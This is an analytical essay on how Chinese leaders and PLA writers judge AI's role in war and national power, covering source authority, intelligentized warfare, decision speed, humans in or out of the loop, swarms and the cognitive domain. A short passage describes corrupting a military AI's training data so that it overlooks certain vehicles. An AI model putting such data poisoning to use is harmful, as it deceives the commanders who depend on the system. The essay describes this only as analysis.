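# How China's Leaders and Military View AI as a Factor in War and National Power

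## Who speaks for China on AI, and what "decisive" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been part of China's official plans for its economy and armed forces since 2017, when the government published a national AI development plan and Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party, called on the military to speed up its use of the technology. Chinese officials, officers and scholars have since written a great deal about how AI will affect war and the balance of power between states, and they disagree. Some expect AI to decide future wars, while others expect human commanders to keep deciding them or think AI matters mainly because it will strengthen the whole economy.

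Outsiders rely almost entirely on published texts to judge which of these views China's leaders and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, really hold. What they can conclude from a text depends largely on who wrote it, who approved it, and what the author meant by calling AI decisive.

### The Party and its army

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and political officers extend the Party's control through the ranks. About two dozen top Party leaders form the Politburo, and a handful of them make up its Standing Committee. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Party texts, notes that the Standing Committee's agendas rarely become public. Xi heads both bodies and chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, so any official position on military AI is at least nominally his.

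Military officers hold few seats at this level, and purges have emptied most of them. The CMC once had seven members, but by late January 2026 only Xi and the discipline chief, Zhang Shengmin, remained in good political standing, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the leadership promoted the commission's one remaining general to the Politburo that October. Very little military writing on AI therefore comes from anyone near the top.

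### How much weight a source carries

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese elite politics, holds that an official statement has the authority of whoever issued it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) bases a reader's guide on this rule. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the Party's Central Committee, because the paper belongs to that committee, while a signed column represents the columnist. For writing on AI, the rule gives roughly this order, from most to least authoritative.

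| Source | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Xi's own words, Party Congress reports, Politburo readouts | The top leadership |
| Party and state plans, defence white papers | The Central Committee, the cabinet or a ministry |
| Signed articles by ministers and generals | One influential official |
| *PLA Daily* (the CMC's newspaper) and *Qiushi* (the Party's theory journal) | The institution, for editorials; otherwise mostly the author |
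| Teaching texts from military academies | The academy and its editors |
| Articles and interviews by individual scholars | The scholar |
| Remarks by company founders | The firm |

The distinction between the top two rows is not sharp. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025) gives the greatest authority to documents that the leadership approves collectively, including five-year plans. A Party Congress report takes about a year to draft, and Party leaders and research teams propose several thousand changes, so individual words matter. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained at length why the new word was more accurate. Party drafters therefore use "decisive" deliberately. In the published summaries of both Politburo sessions on AI,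 Xi calls the technology "strategic", and the word "decisive" does not appear.

The ranking has exceptions lower down. A *PLA Daily* editorial can outrank a general's signed article because it has an institution behind it. But much of what the newspaper prints on AI is signed work by officers and academy staff, which explains its place in the table. Wang's example of a signed article by a senior official is a 2015 piece on the timetable for China's national "rejuvenation" by Qu Qingshan, then director of the Party's history office. Qu knew the subject as well as anyone, and his view may well have matched the leaders' thinking, but the piece appeared under his own name in a Beijing city newspaper, so it counts as one influential person's view.

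Specialists differ over which edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA teaching text, to trust. Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the 2020 edition, from the PLA's National Defense University, as a core text for senior officers with new detail on AI in war. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, prefers the 2013 edition from the Academy of Military Sciences and finds mostly recycled thinking in the later one. The 2013 edition has the higher standing, but it predates almost all of the PLA's current writing on AI.

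Company founders rank last because they have no authority to state policy, even if they know more than anyone above them about what the systems can do. Foreign headlines often draw on the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the *People's Daily*. Miller says nothing in it is authoritative in a meaningful sense.

Low-ranking texts can still be useful because their ideas can move up into policy. In Wang's reconstruction, the goal of a "world-class military", which Xi announced in 2016, very likely grew out of earlier writing by air force theorists about a "world-class air force". An academy article on AI may be an early version of later policy or may go nowhere, and outsiders can't tell which when it is published.

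### Study sessions and readouts

Xi's fullest statements on AI come from Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the members on one subject. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) explains that the Politburo's ordinary meetings take place roughly monthly and deal with policy proposals and progress on earlier ones. Two study sessions have dealt with AI, one in October 2018 and one in April 2025. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives an English text of the first, and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* gives one of the second. A session on 30 July 2026, also in the CSIS collection, covered the modernization of the armed forces.

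A typical Politburo study session lasts about two hours, according to Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. Party staff manage the topic and content beforehand, so the lecture should not surprise anyone in charge. Qin Yaqing, who spoke on world politics in 2004, prepared his 45-minute talk over four months and several mock seminars. Speakers may go through as many as three dress rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

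University of Nottingham's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* lists several purposes for the sessions besides learning, including signalling the leadership's priorities to lower officials, publicizing new policies and forging consensus at the top. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the lectures may sometimes have changed policy. One 2006 lecturer on education believed that theirs had, since subsidies for poor rural students rose afterwards. Gore thinks Xi has since used the sessions more to present his own ideas. Scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, but 35 of the speakers in Xi's first term were officials, executives or other non-scholars. Both AI sessions followed the older pattern of having professors lecture, but ChinaTalk still interprets such sessions as confirming a policy line rather than changing it. A session on AI is good evidence that Xi wants officials to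 treat AI as a priority, but not that anyone attending changed their mind.

Afterwards, the public gets a readout, an official summary usually from the state news agency Xinhua. It names the subject and the lecturer and gives selected parts of Xi's remarks. The lecture and the discussion stay private, so readers of the April 2025 readout can't tell whether a Politburo member asked if AI would decide a war with the United States. Occasionally the Party releases a full speech much later. Xi's remarks at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics came out in August 2020, when they suited a campaign.

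### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA texts divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips the force with engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects that equipment through sensors, networks and information technology. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) builds AI into weapons, command and support, and PLA writers call the kind of war they expect to follow "intelligentized warfare". In a drone, for example, mechanization provides the airframe and engine, informatization provides the data link to headquarters, and intelligentization provides the software that lets the drone pick out targets or coordinate with other drones on its own.

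The stages overlap. *PLA Daily* was already running articles on an intelligentized military revolution in January 2016, when much of the force still lacked modern equipment. Xi took up the term in October 2017, when he called on the PLA to accelerate "military intelligentization" in his report to the 19th Party Congress. The 2019 defence white paper treated intelligentized warfare as just emerging, and as something the PLA had to prepare for while it finished mechanizing and connected its forces. By late 2020 the official line was to develop all three together. An officer who praises intelligentization may therefore be describing a goal for the 2030s while the PLA is still working on the two earlier stages.

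### Three claims inside one word

"Decisive" can stand for at least three different claims about AI.

One meaning of "decisive" is that AI determines who wins a battle, because the side with better AI sees, chooses and strikes faster. Some PLA writers expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. An advantage in AI can still be temporary, because a loser that survives can copy the winner's methods, as armies did with tanks and radar.

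"Decisive" can also mean that AI determines national power over the long run. In this view, AI is like electricity, a general-purpose technology that gradually raises productivity in factories, laboratories and offices. Years of steady adoption matter more than invention, so a country could build superb military AI and still fall behind if the rest of its economy adopted AI too slowly.

The strongest claim is that whoever first reaches a certain threshold in AI gains a lead that nobody can reverse, often called a decisive strategic advantage. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The reasoning is that such a system could speed up research, including research on AI itself, so a lead of a few months would grow, whereas an ordinary technological lead would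 shrink.

A source can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A general may believe that AI will win battles and have no opinion on superintelligence. An economic planner may expect AI to determine the ranking of nations by mid-century but think wars depend on shipbuilding and morale. Belief in each claim should also lead to different behaviour. Belief in the battle claim should show up in weapons purchases and training, and belief in the long-run claim in schooling and subsidies for factories that adopt AI. Someone who believed in the threshold would spend heavily on the most advanced models and the chips to train them, and would be alarmed if a rival led by even one year.

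### From a text to a belief

In the April 2025 readout, Xi said that to "take the lead and gain an advantage in the field of artificial intelligence", China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. Few sources could rank higher. Xi was describing a lead in AI and did not say what it would do to a war or a rival state, so the sentence does not make the threshold claim, although a hurried reader might think it does because it implies a race with a winner. The Chinese phrase translated as "take the lead", *zhanling xianji*, is closer to "seize the early opening", which leaves room for others to arrive later. Xi was also probably addressing the ministries and universities that would have to fund basic research and carry it out. Read this way, the sentence is solid evidence that he wants China ahead in AI and thinks its basic research is too weak. It is consistent with all three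 claims about decisiveness but does not show which, if any, he holds.

When many officials repeat a claim, the repetition is weaker evidence of their views than it seems. The Party announces policy through set phrases, *tifa*, and officials show loyalty by repeating them word for word, a practice called *biaotai*. If a hundred officers write that the PLA must accelerate intelligentization, this shows that they heard the order but doesn't reveal their private opinions. Wang also warns against counting words within a document. Foreign analysts emphasized that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, although a Party newspaper had criticized that way of reading documents in 2012. A missing phrase can reveal more, because a senior official who declines to repeat a new slogan may be resisting it.

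Real argument happens in internal channels, and outsiders see only the result, which may suggest more agreement than there is. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that when a directive comes from "the Center", a decision by a few people can look like the collective will of a much larger body.

China has become more secretive as interest in the subject has grown. Rules from February 2025 restrict what anyone in China may post online about the military. Morris reports that *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's most authoritative journals, appears to have stopped public access, and that the PLA has never released the full text of its 2020 guidelines on joint operations. As of July 2026, China's latest defence white paper dated from 2019, so its account of AI predates ChatGPT.

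Xinhua's English reports often leave out much of what the Chinese ones contain, and they can shift the meaning. In April 2025 Xi called AI a potential "international" public good, which Xinhua translated as "global". According to ChinaTalk, the two words differ because "international" describes dealings between particular countries, some of which may get better terms than others. The official English version of the 2015 defence white paper translated *zhinenghua* as "smart", so a search for "intelligentization" would find nothing.

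The texts still have value. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* reproduces advice from the analyst Peter Mattis, who warns against taking PLA publications at face value but points out that a large military needs a professional conversation about equipment and tactics, and can only hold it in the open. Officers who write about AI are often trying to persuade or instruct each other. Morris calls doctrinal texts guideposts to behaviour but says they cannot predict it.

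Reading Chinese texts is usually better than guessing. In war games at RAND and elsewhere, Morris has watched American colleagues playing China strike civilians or launch nuclear weapons early on, which contradicts both the historical record and the PLA's own textbooks. They were guessing based on what they would do in China's place. With AI, too, an American who already believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest can easily read that belief into a Chinese sentence about taking the lead.

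## The case in PLA writing that AI will decide wars

Some PLA writers hold a strong version of the claim that AI will decide battles, and expect human commanders to matter less once fighting begins. A board game and an American defence programme prompted this thinking more than any war did.

### AlphaGo, the Third Offset and the battlefield singularity

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. It quotes a Chinese commentary that compares the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. The match impressed PLA strategists because a machine had weighed up a complicated position and chosen a plan, which had seemed to be a commander's job.

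Comparing war to Go leaves out much of what makes war hard. Go players take turns and see the whole board, while a commander sees at best part of an enemy force that hides, lies and moves without waiting. AlphaGo's success would carry over to war only if sensors and data first made the battlefield much more like a Go board, and much of the later writing is about how they could do that.

In 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, a programme to restore its technological lead over rivals through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. PLA researchers followed it closely. They also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build software that would suggest courses of action to a commander and predict their outcomes. According to Kania, they paid this attention because the PLA had fallen behind in the previous military revolution, in information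 technology, and its thinkers feared that AI would open another "generational gap" with the United States.

Chen Hanghui, a PLA scholar, predicted a "battlefield singularity", when combat would outpace human decisions. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to being "on the loop", where machines make the individual decisions and a person supervises and can step in. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command. Kania used the phrase in her report's title but attributed the prediction only to "certain PLA thinkers", and found no agreed PLA theory of AI in war.

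Futurists use "singularity" for the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. For a battlefield singularity, it would be enough for a narrow system to track targets and assign weapons faster than any military staff could.

### Speed, and the pressure to remove the human

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed the next stage of the discussion for CNA, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US Navy. They read 52 articles from Party, state and military outlets, published between Xi's October 2017 call for intelligentization and December 2020. A common argument in them concerns the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. A force that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the last change, so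 the slower side may give sensible orders for a situation that no longer exists.

*Understanding the Change in Ways of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare* (Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, *PLA Daily*, 2026) explains how AI would speed up the loop. Algorithms would take in electromagnetic signals, network data, communications, and observations from soldiers, drones and reconnaissance platforms. Zhang and Meng expect commanders in future wars to have too much information, so the algorithms would discard most of it and sort the rest by reliability and timeliness. In seconds or even milliseconds, they would produce a picture of the whole battlefield that no human brain could assemble. They might even identify from the enemy's communications how a particular commander likes to give orders.

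The commander then receives a set of possible plans, each with estimated odds and costs. The best plan keeps changing as the battle does, so Zhang and Meng advise choosing one that is good enough now rather than searching for the ideal one. They claim that a force that used to respond late would gain the initiative, because it would get warning of the enemy's next move and could act before it came.

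As AI speeds up the other steps in a strike, human approval accounts for more of the delay. In an example with invented numbers, a machine takes 30 minutes to find a target, identify it and assign a weapon, and an officer takes 5 minutes to approve the strike. Approval is 14% of the 35-minute cycle, so removing the officer would save little time. If better AI cuts the machine steps to 1 minute, approval becomes 83% of a 6-minute cycle. Making the machine steps instantaneous would then shorten the cycle only to 5 minutes, while removing the officer would shorten it to 1. An enemy that had removed its officer could complete six cycles in the time it takes to complete one with an officer.

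| Illustrative cycle | Machine steps | Human approval | Total | Approval's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 min | 5 min | 35 min | 14% |
| With AI | 1 min | 5 min | 6 min | 83% |
| With AI, no approval | 1 min | 0 min | 1 min | 0% |

This is why theorists who praise fast sensors often go on to discuss whether a person should approve strikes at all. But the example assumes that the officer must approve every strike separately. If the officer spent the same 5 minutes approving a rule that covered 50 strikes, approval would take an average of 6 seconds per strike.

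In *Grasping the Characteristics of the Combat System's Evolution towards Intelligentization* (*PLA Daily*, 2026), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng propose something very close to this. Commanders would concentrate on writing rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and many "micro-decision centres" would act on their own within those rules. A person would still have authority over the system, but nobody would have reviewed the particular strike. Sheng and colleagues describe a path from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and, possibly, out of the loop.

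Most of the writers in CNA's sample wanted people in command, above all at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical fighting. Only a minority expected war to become so fast and complex that machines would replace people completely.

Competition could still push armies further than their own theorists would like. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) described a prisoner's dilemma in which AI systems are neither robust nor predictable, but all the great powers keep pursuing them because none dares fall behind a rival. The same writer warned that shorter decision times could weaken or end human supervision and would make striking first more tempting. Some of the authors Pollpeter and Kerrigan read also expected AI to favour first strikes.

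### Finding the few targets that matter

Striking quickly is of little use if the targets are wrong, and PLA theorists see choosing the right ones as a task for AI. They treat a modern military as an operational system whose sensors, command posts, communications and weapons depend on each other. A few well-chosen strikes could therefore leave most of an enemy's equipment intact but useless.

A March 2021 *PLA Daily* article on precision strikes describes using image recognition, language processing and other machine-learning methods to match and sort intelligence data. The data would come from open-source material on the internet and from many kinds of sensor, including unmanned scouts that cover the blind spots of older ones. Human analysts would add their own judgement to identify the core of the enemy's command system and its key targets. The software might also recognize individual people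 and predict their movements. According to the article, a small, sudden strike would then achieve what once took a large campaign.

The article's evidence is weak. Its only historical case is the American discovery of Osama bin Laden in 2011, which it credits to big-data analysis. Public accounts give most of the credit to years of intelligence work on a courier. The case is also a poor model for war against a major power, because the CIA had years to find one man, while the PLA might have only minutes to find hundreds of moving targets.

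The theorists also promise that AI will expose the enemy's critical nodes and leave their own side without any, but it can't fully do both against an equal opponent. Zhang and Meng want to spread sensing and judgement across many points in the force, so that the rest can carry on if the enemy destroys a command post. An American force organized in the same way would have fewer critical nodes for Chinese AI to find.

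### Swarms

A swarm consists of many cheap drones that follow shared rules and carry enough software to react to their neighbours. They can coordinate an attack without an operator for each drone or a command link that the enemy can jam. The claimed advantage is saturation, meaning that if the drones outnumber a warship's limited supply of interceptors, some get through. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms this way against American aircraft carriers.

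Swarms would also change who does the fighting. *The Military Impact of Artificial Intelligence as Seen by the PLA* (Iida, 2020), a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, found that PLA writers expected unmanned systems to take over at the front while people withdrew to the rear to decide strategy and direct campaigns.

Some writers in CNA's survey argue that because such weapons are cheap, governments may be readier to start a war if fighting with robots takes less money and fewer lives, and weaker countries may use them to "even the odds" against stronger ones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read this as a sign that Chinese writers see AI as a way to defeat the United States. They may well be right, but in a war over Taiwan, the defenders would be the weaker side and could also buy cheap drones to use against China.

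### The cognitive domain

The last mechanism targets what PLA writers call the cognitive domain, the contest over what an enemy's commanders, troops and public perceive and decide. Iida found that these writers extended the battlefield to the minds of national leaders. The methods are false or altered data, propaganda, and attacks on the computers and algorithms an enemy uses to understand events. They are meant to give the enemy a wrong picture of the battle and weaken its will to keep fighting. For some writers in CNA's sample, the goal is Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting.

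AI adds a second kind of target, the software that interprets an army's sensor data. An attacker can mislead this software without deceiving a person directly. Corrupted training data might cause a system to overlook a certain type of vehicle, for example, and the commander would trust the result because the system is usually right. The cognitive argument is therefore a useful check on the argument about speed, since a force that decides quickly on false data also makes mistakes quickly.

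Of all the mechanisms, this one offers the largest gain, but how it would make a government give up is the least clear. A drone either hits a ship or doesn't, but nobody can say in advance how much disinformation would break a country's will, or whether it would strengthen that will instead.

### From theory to textbook

PLA academics told Kania in 2017 that some instructors had begun to include AI in their teaching on future war. By 2020, the subject was firmly established in the National Defense University's edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls that edition a decisive turn in doctrine that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. According to Mayer, the book ties AI to the Party's absolute leadership of the army and presents it as a way for senior leaders to decide faster, without giving junior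 officers more freedom.

Mayer's article is short and not always reliable. For instance, it cites a piece on China's nuclear programme to support a claim about AI helping leaders monitor operations. Other evidence gives stronger reasons to doubt the word "doctrine". The top leadership formally tells the PLA which kind of war to prepare for through a strategic guideline, not a textbook. In late 2024, Chai and Hsieh (2024) still wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, that the PLA might one day change its guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had likewise concluded that the PLA had no official understanding yet of the basic nature of intelligent warfare, and thought it would need one before it could write doctrine. By 2020, senior officers were being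 trained to think about this kind of war, which is significant but a smaller step than ordering the whole force to prepare for it.

### Overtaking on the bend

The theory may appeal to Chinese readers most because it suggests that the PLA could overtake the U.S. military. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission when Kania wrote, urged the PLA to seize a chance to *wandao chaoche*, or overtake on the bend. The car in front usually keeps its lead on a straight road, but a driver behind can get past on a bend, where everyone has to slow down and steer. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu warned. He thought AI would change how the PLA organizes its units, what equipment it buys, and how it fights.

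The reasoning is that American strength rests on carriers, aircraft and networks built over decades for an earlier kind of war. Instead of spending decades trying to match them, China could compete hardest in a field where the United States has no settled lead. Kania saw this as a possible break with the PLA's older habit of building weapons to exploit particular American weaknesses, because the PLA would now also try to out-innovate the United States.

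Kania warned that understanding a military revolution early does not help much without the means to carry it out. In the information-technology revolution, Soviet theorists were the first to understand how sensors and precision weapons could work together, but the United States had the better technology and got the benefit. Kania judged that the PLA, unlike the Soviet army, now had the necessary technology. Chai and Hsieh, writing after the American chip restrictions, were less optimistic about China's prospects. They agreed that AI had given China a chance to narrow the gap, but they did not expect China to reverse its lag in military AI soon, partly because of those restrictions. They thought it more likely that China would concentrate on selected areas and combine existing equipment in new ways.

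Analysts disagree somewhat over whether the PLA also hopes AI will make up for its officers' weaknesses. Kania suggested that it might, since PLA leaders often distrust their subordinates and bypass several levels of command to direct small units themselves. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article among their 52 that recommended AI as a remedy for poor command skills, although the PLA openly criticizes its officers for them. The idea may be too embarrassing to publish. In print, Chinese writers instead discuss AI as a way to overcome American technology.

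### What the articles of late 2026 add

*PLA Daily* published a run of theory articles on AI in October and November 2026, a few months after Xi's study session on modernizing the armed forces, so some of their enthusiasm may be a response to a signal from the leadership. The articles repeat much from the earlier literature, including the OODA loop, but several of their arguments go beyond it.

Some PLA writing argues that an army should improve while it fights. *PLA Daily*'s *How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age* (2026) defines "wartime evolution" as a process in which a combat system learns, reorganizes and updates itself during operations, repairing its weaknesses and adding new functions. Sheng and colleagues base a theory of victory on a similar idea. They argue that each side's strength in older wars was largely fixed before the first battle, but that in an intelligentized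 war, combat produces data that improves the algorithms, which then produce better results in the next fight. In their theory, no advantage prepared in peacetime lasts long, and the side that learns faster grows stronger as the war goes on while its opponent grows weaker.

The earlier literature held that AI would be decisive because it was fast within a single decision cycle, which encouraged some writers to think about first strikes and short wars. Sheng and colleagues argue that the rate of improvement over months also matters, so a side that loses the opening battles could still win by improving faster. That side's lead would grow with time, as in arguments about superintelligence, but it would come from fighting an enemy rather than from AI research, and they never suggest it would be permanent.

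Nobody has shown that it would grow this way. The enemy also learns, and every change in its tactics makes some of the collected data useless. In 2017, Kania doubted whether the PLA could gather and share enough data on its own and its rivals' forces to train algorithms properly.

Sheng and colleagues also divide the change into stages. AI first improves particular tasks within the existing organization. Past a certain scale, the organization itself has to change, with fewer layers of command and more autonomy for units. Finally, the system learns and adapts by itself. They give no dates for these stages. They insist that the last stage does not simply mean war without people, and they list its dangers at length: systems whose reasoning even their developers can't fully follow, poisoned data, and a single failure that spreads through automated decisions until the whole force breaks down.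 Their remedies include human checkpoints in the decision chain and final human control. These remedies seem inconsistent with their forecast that people may end up outside the loop, and they do not explain how a human checkpoint would keep up with the tempo they describe.

Zhang and Meng also argue that the side with the more advanced and adaptable cognitive system will understand a battle better than the side with more experience. Commanders could consult large AI models that draw on records of past wars and exercises. A model might recommend a plan that nobody had considered, or the opposite of what the commander would do by instinct. An army could then store and improve its skill in command instead of depending on a few geniuses.

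The belief that AI will decide wars is convenient for the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, while the American military has fought several. This gives PLA writers a reason to find the belief attractive whatever the evidence, though it may still be true. As evidence, they mostly describe what AI systems would do if they worked.

Zhang Xicheng (2026) writes with a new urgency in *Striving to Be First on the Track of Intelligentization*. He compares preparing for intelligentized war to a compulsory exam question where the first to answer gets the marks. He argues that whoever takes the lead in fields such as unmanned combat will define the future, and that anyone slightly slow will find it very hard to overtake on the bend later. Liu had used the same phrase in 2017 to describe an opportunity for China. In Zhang Xicheng's version, the opportunity is closing, and a country that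 misses it may not get another. Of these texts, his comes closest to claiming that an early lead in AI would last.

Elsewhere in the article, he complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old habits and use intelligent platforms with the thinking of mechanized war. He calls even the most advanced machine a "technological ornament" if its data does not connect to anything and nobody knows how to use it. These complaints are more credible than the predictions because a writer promoting intelligentization has little reason to invent them. They suggest that in late 2026 the PLA was still working out how to use the intelligent equipment it had already bought.

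Other contributors drew on the authority of Marxism. *PLA Daily*'s *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's observation that new military technology forces changes in ways of fighting, often against the will of commanders. Many writers in CNA's sample had used Marxist and Maoist teaching to argue the opposite, that people remain the decisive factor. *PLA Daily* also published differing views that autumn. In October, its *Military Rules Before Algorithms* (2026) argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by technology alone, but also required new organization, tactics and command.

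The most official recent development is a new edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms, which the PLA announced in late November. It replaces the 2011 edition and applies to the entire force. Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026), in *New Terms in the New Edition of "Military Terminology"*, report that more than 80% of the content is new and that "unmanned swarm saturation attack" appears for the first time, so at least one of the theorists' favourite methods now has an official name. But an expert from the Academy of Military Sciences who worked on the dictionary told them that it meets the needs of joint operations "under future informatized conditions". "Informatized" is the older term, and the expert still used it to describe future war nine years after Xi called for intelligentization.

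### Borrowed concepts and authors without commands

Much of this writing may simply repeat American thinking. The OODA loop came from an American colonel, and the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" came from American debates about autonomous weapons. Kania found that the PLA had mostly adapted its ideas about human-machine teams from US writing, often without defining them clearly. If PLA authors are only reporting what the Pentagon plans, their articles are weak evidence of what the PLA believes.

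PLA writers can borrow an idea and still believe it, however, and armies have always studied their rivals. In places these writers depart from their American models, and the departures are better evidence of PLA thinking than the shared vocabulary is, because a writer who was only copying would have had no reason to make them. The Third Offset relied on teams of humans and machines, with human judgement at the centre, while some PLA thinkers openly discussed taking people out of the loop. The theory of wartime evolution and the hope of overtaking the United States on a bend also serve Chinese concerns.

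The borrowing also affects American readers, more than Chinese ones. PLA authors cite American programmes as proof that AI will transform war. American analysts then cite the PLA authors as a reason to move faster, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan do when they advise the US military to increase its use of AI. Each side can treat the other's interest as confirmation, even if neither has much evidence from combat.

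The other objection is that these writers may lack the rank to speak for the PLA. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the articles they read may not represent official policy, and the *PLA Daily* pieces by Sheng and colleagues, by Zhang and Meng, and by Zhang Xicheng do not give the writers' posts. People who write theory do not buy weapons or plan campaigns, and they have a reason to predict revolutions, since a revolution makes their subject important.

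Some people with real authority also promoted these technologies, but they made much weaker claims than the theorists. The CMC's Joint Staff Department, which handles joint operations, called for the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in planning and operational command. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, who commanded the army forces of the Northern Theater, recommended big data as a way to clear the fog of war. Both wanted better tools for commanders, and neither said that AI would decide a war or that people should be removed from decision-making.

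Liu's prediction of a profound military revolution is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, because he was a lieutenant general who ran a commission of the CMC. But his job was to promote new technology, and Kania expected parts of the PLA to invoke intelligentization when competing for money. Liu also thought the highest form of future intelligence would be a hybrid of human and machine, and even he did not forecast a war fought by machines alone.

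## The case in PLA writing that commanders, not machines, decide wars

More published PLA writers give AI a supporting role than expect it to take over the fighting. The first group mostly agrees with the second about speed and data, but disagrees about who should decide. Software can sort sensor reports, draft plans and predict how each might turn out, but they think a human officer has to choose the plan and take responsibility for the result.

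### Judgement and responsibility

Part of the case is that people have abilities AI lacks. A *PLA Daily* article published on New Year's Eve 2024, summarized in The Week (2025), called AI a tool that human judgement must guide. According to the article, AI can analyse data, run simulations and help with planning, but only people have the autonomy and creativity that a battlefield demands. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, similarly writes that the PLA's AI-driven simulations let commanders rehearse a battle but leave out the chaos of a real one.

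The rest of the case concerns responsibility. A 2025 *PLA Daily* article, cited in Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), argues that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College also holds that a model can't take responsibility, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026). He therefore wants its users to learn what to ask it, know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable.

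The argument that humans decide wars because they are more capable than machines could stop holding as the technology improves, and some PLA authors say so. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) describes *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 that called humans the decisive factor in war but allowed for a future "technological singularity" after which AI might surpass them. Another view in that year's articles was that AI had a good chance of outperforming most commanders, since it had already beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam.

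Better technology would not affect the argument from responsibility, because nobody could court-martial a machine, however good its plans were. But this argument is about who ought to decide. It is little help in predicting who would win, since an army that keeps a responsible officer in charge of every strike could still lose to one that doesn't.

Caution about AI is also the safer position to publish, because it fits the accepted Maoist teaching that people decide wars. An officer who calls the human the "leading factor", as a 2018 *PLA Daily* article did, is repeating that teaching. The phrase is therefore weaker evidence of what the officer privately believes than the specific complaints about data and testing that often appear alongside it.

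### What "the commander decides" allows

An imaginary air-defence battery shows how much control an officer keeps in, on and out of the loop.

| Arrangement | What the officer does | How the officer can stop a shot |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each shot | Refuses approval |
| On the loop | Watches while the battery picks targets and fires | Overrides it in time |
| Out of the loop | Sets the area, hours and target types, then switches the battery on | Has no chance to stop a particular shot |

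According to Lim, *PLA Daily* presents having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop as a progression in which commanders hand over limited autonomy and keep the authority to step in. They are less able to use that authority at each stage. An officer on the loop may have two seconds to override a shot, and an officer out of the loop made the only decision hours earlier. Yet a writer could claim in all three cases that the commander decides, because a commander set the rules and bears the blame. Someone who insists on human authority may therefore also favour weapons that choose their own targets.

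Some PLA writers would also let AI share in command. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes an expectation that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with AI and officers each making the decisions they are suited to. AI would be more than an assistant but would not replace officers.

### Counting the articles

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, measured how often *PLA Daily* prints the cautious view. He searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then used combinations of Chinese keywords to find those that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

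| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Also assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The assertion appeared in the newspaper less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025. Its frequency grew faster than coverage of AI as a whole, so enthusiasm for the technology did not displace it. But Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase came from the newspaper publishing more on that subject, and only a little from its writers making the point more often when they covered it.

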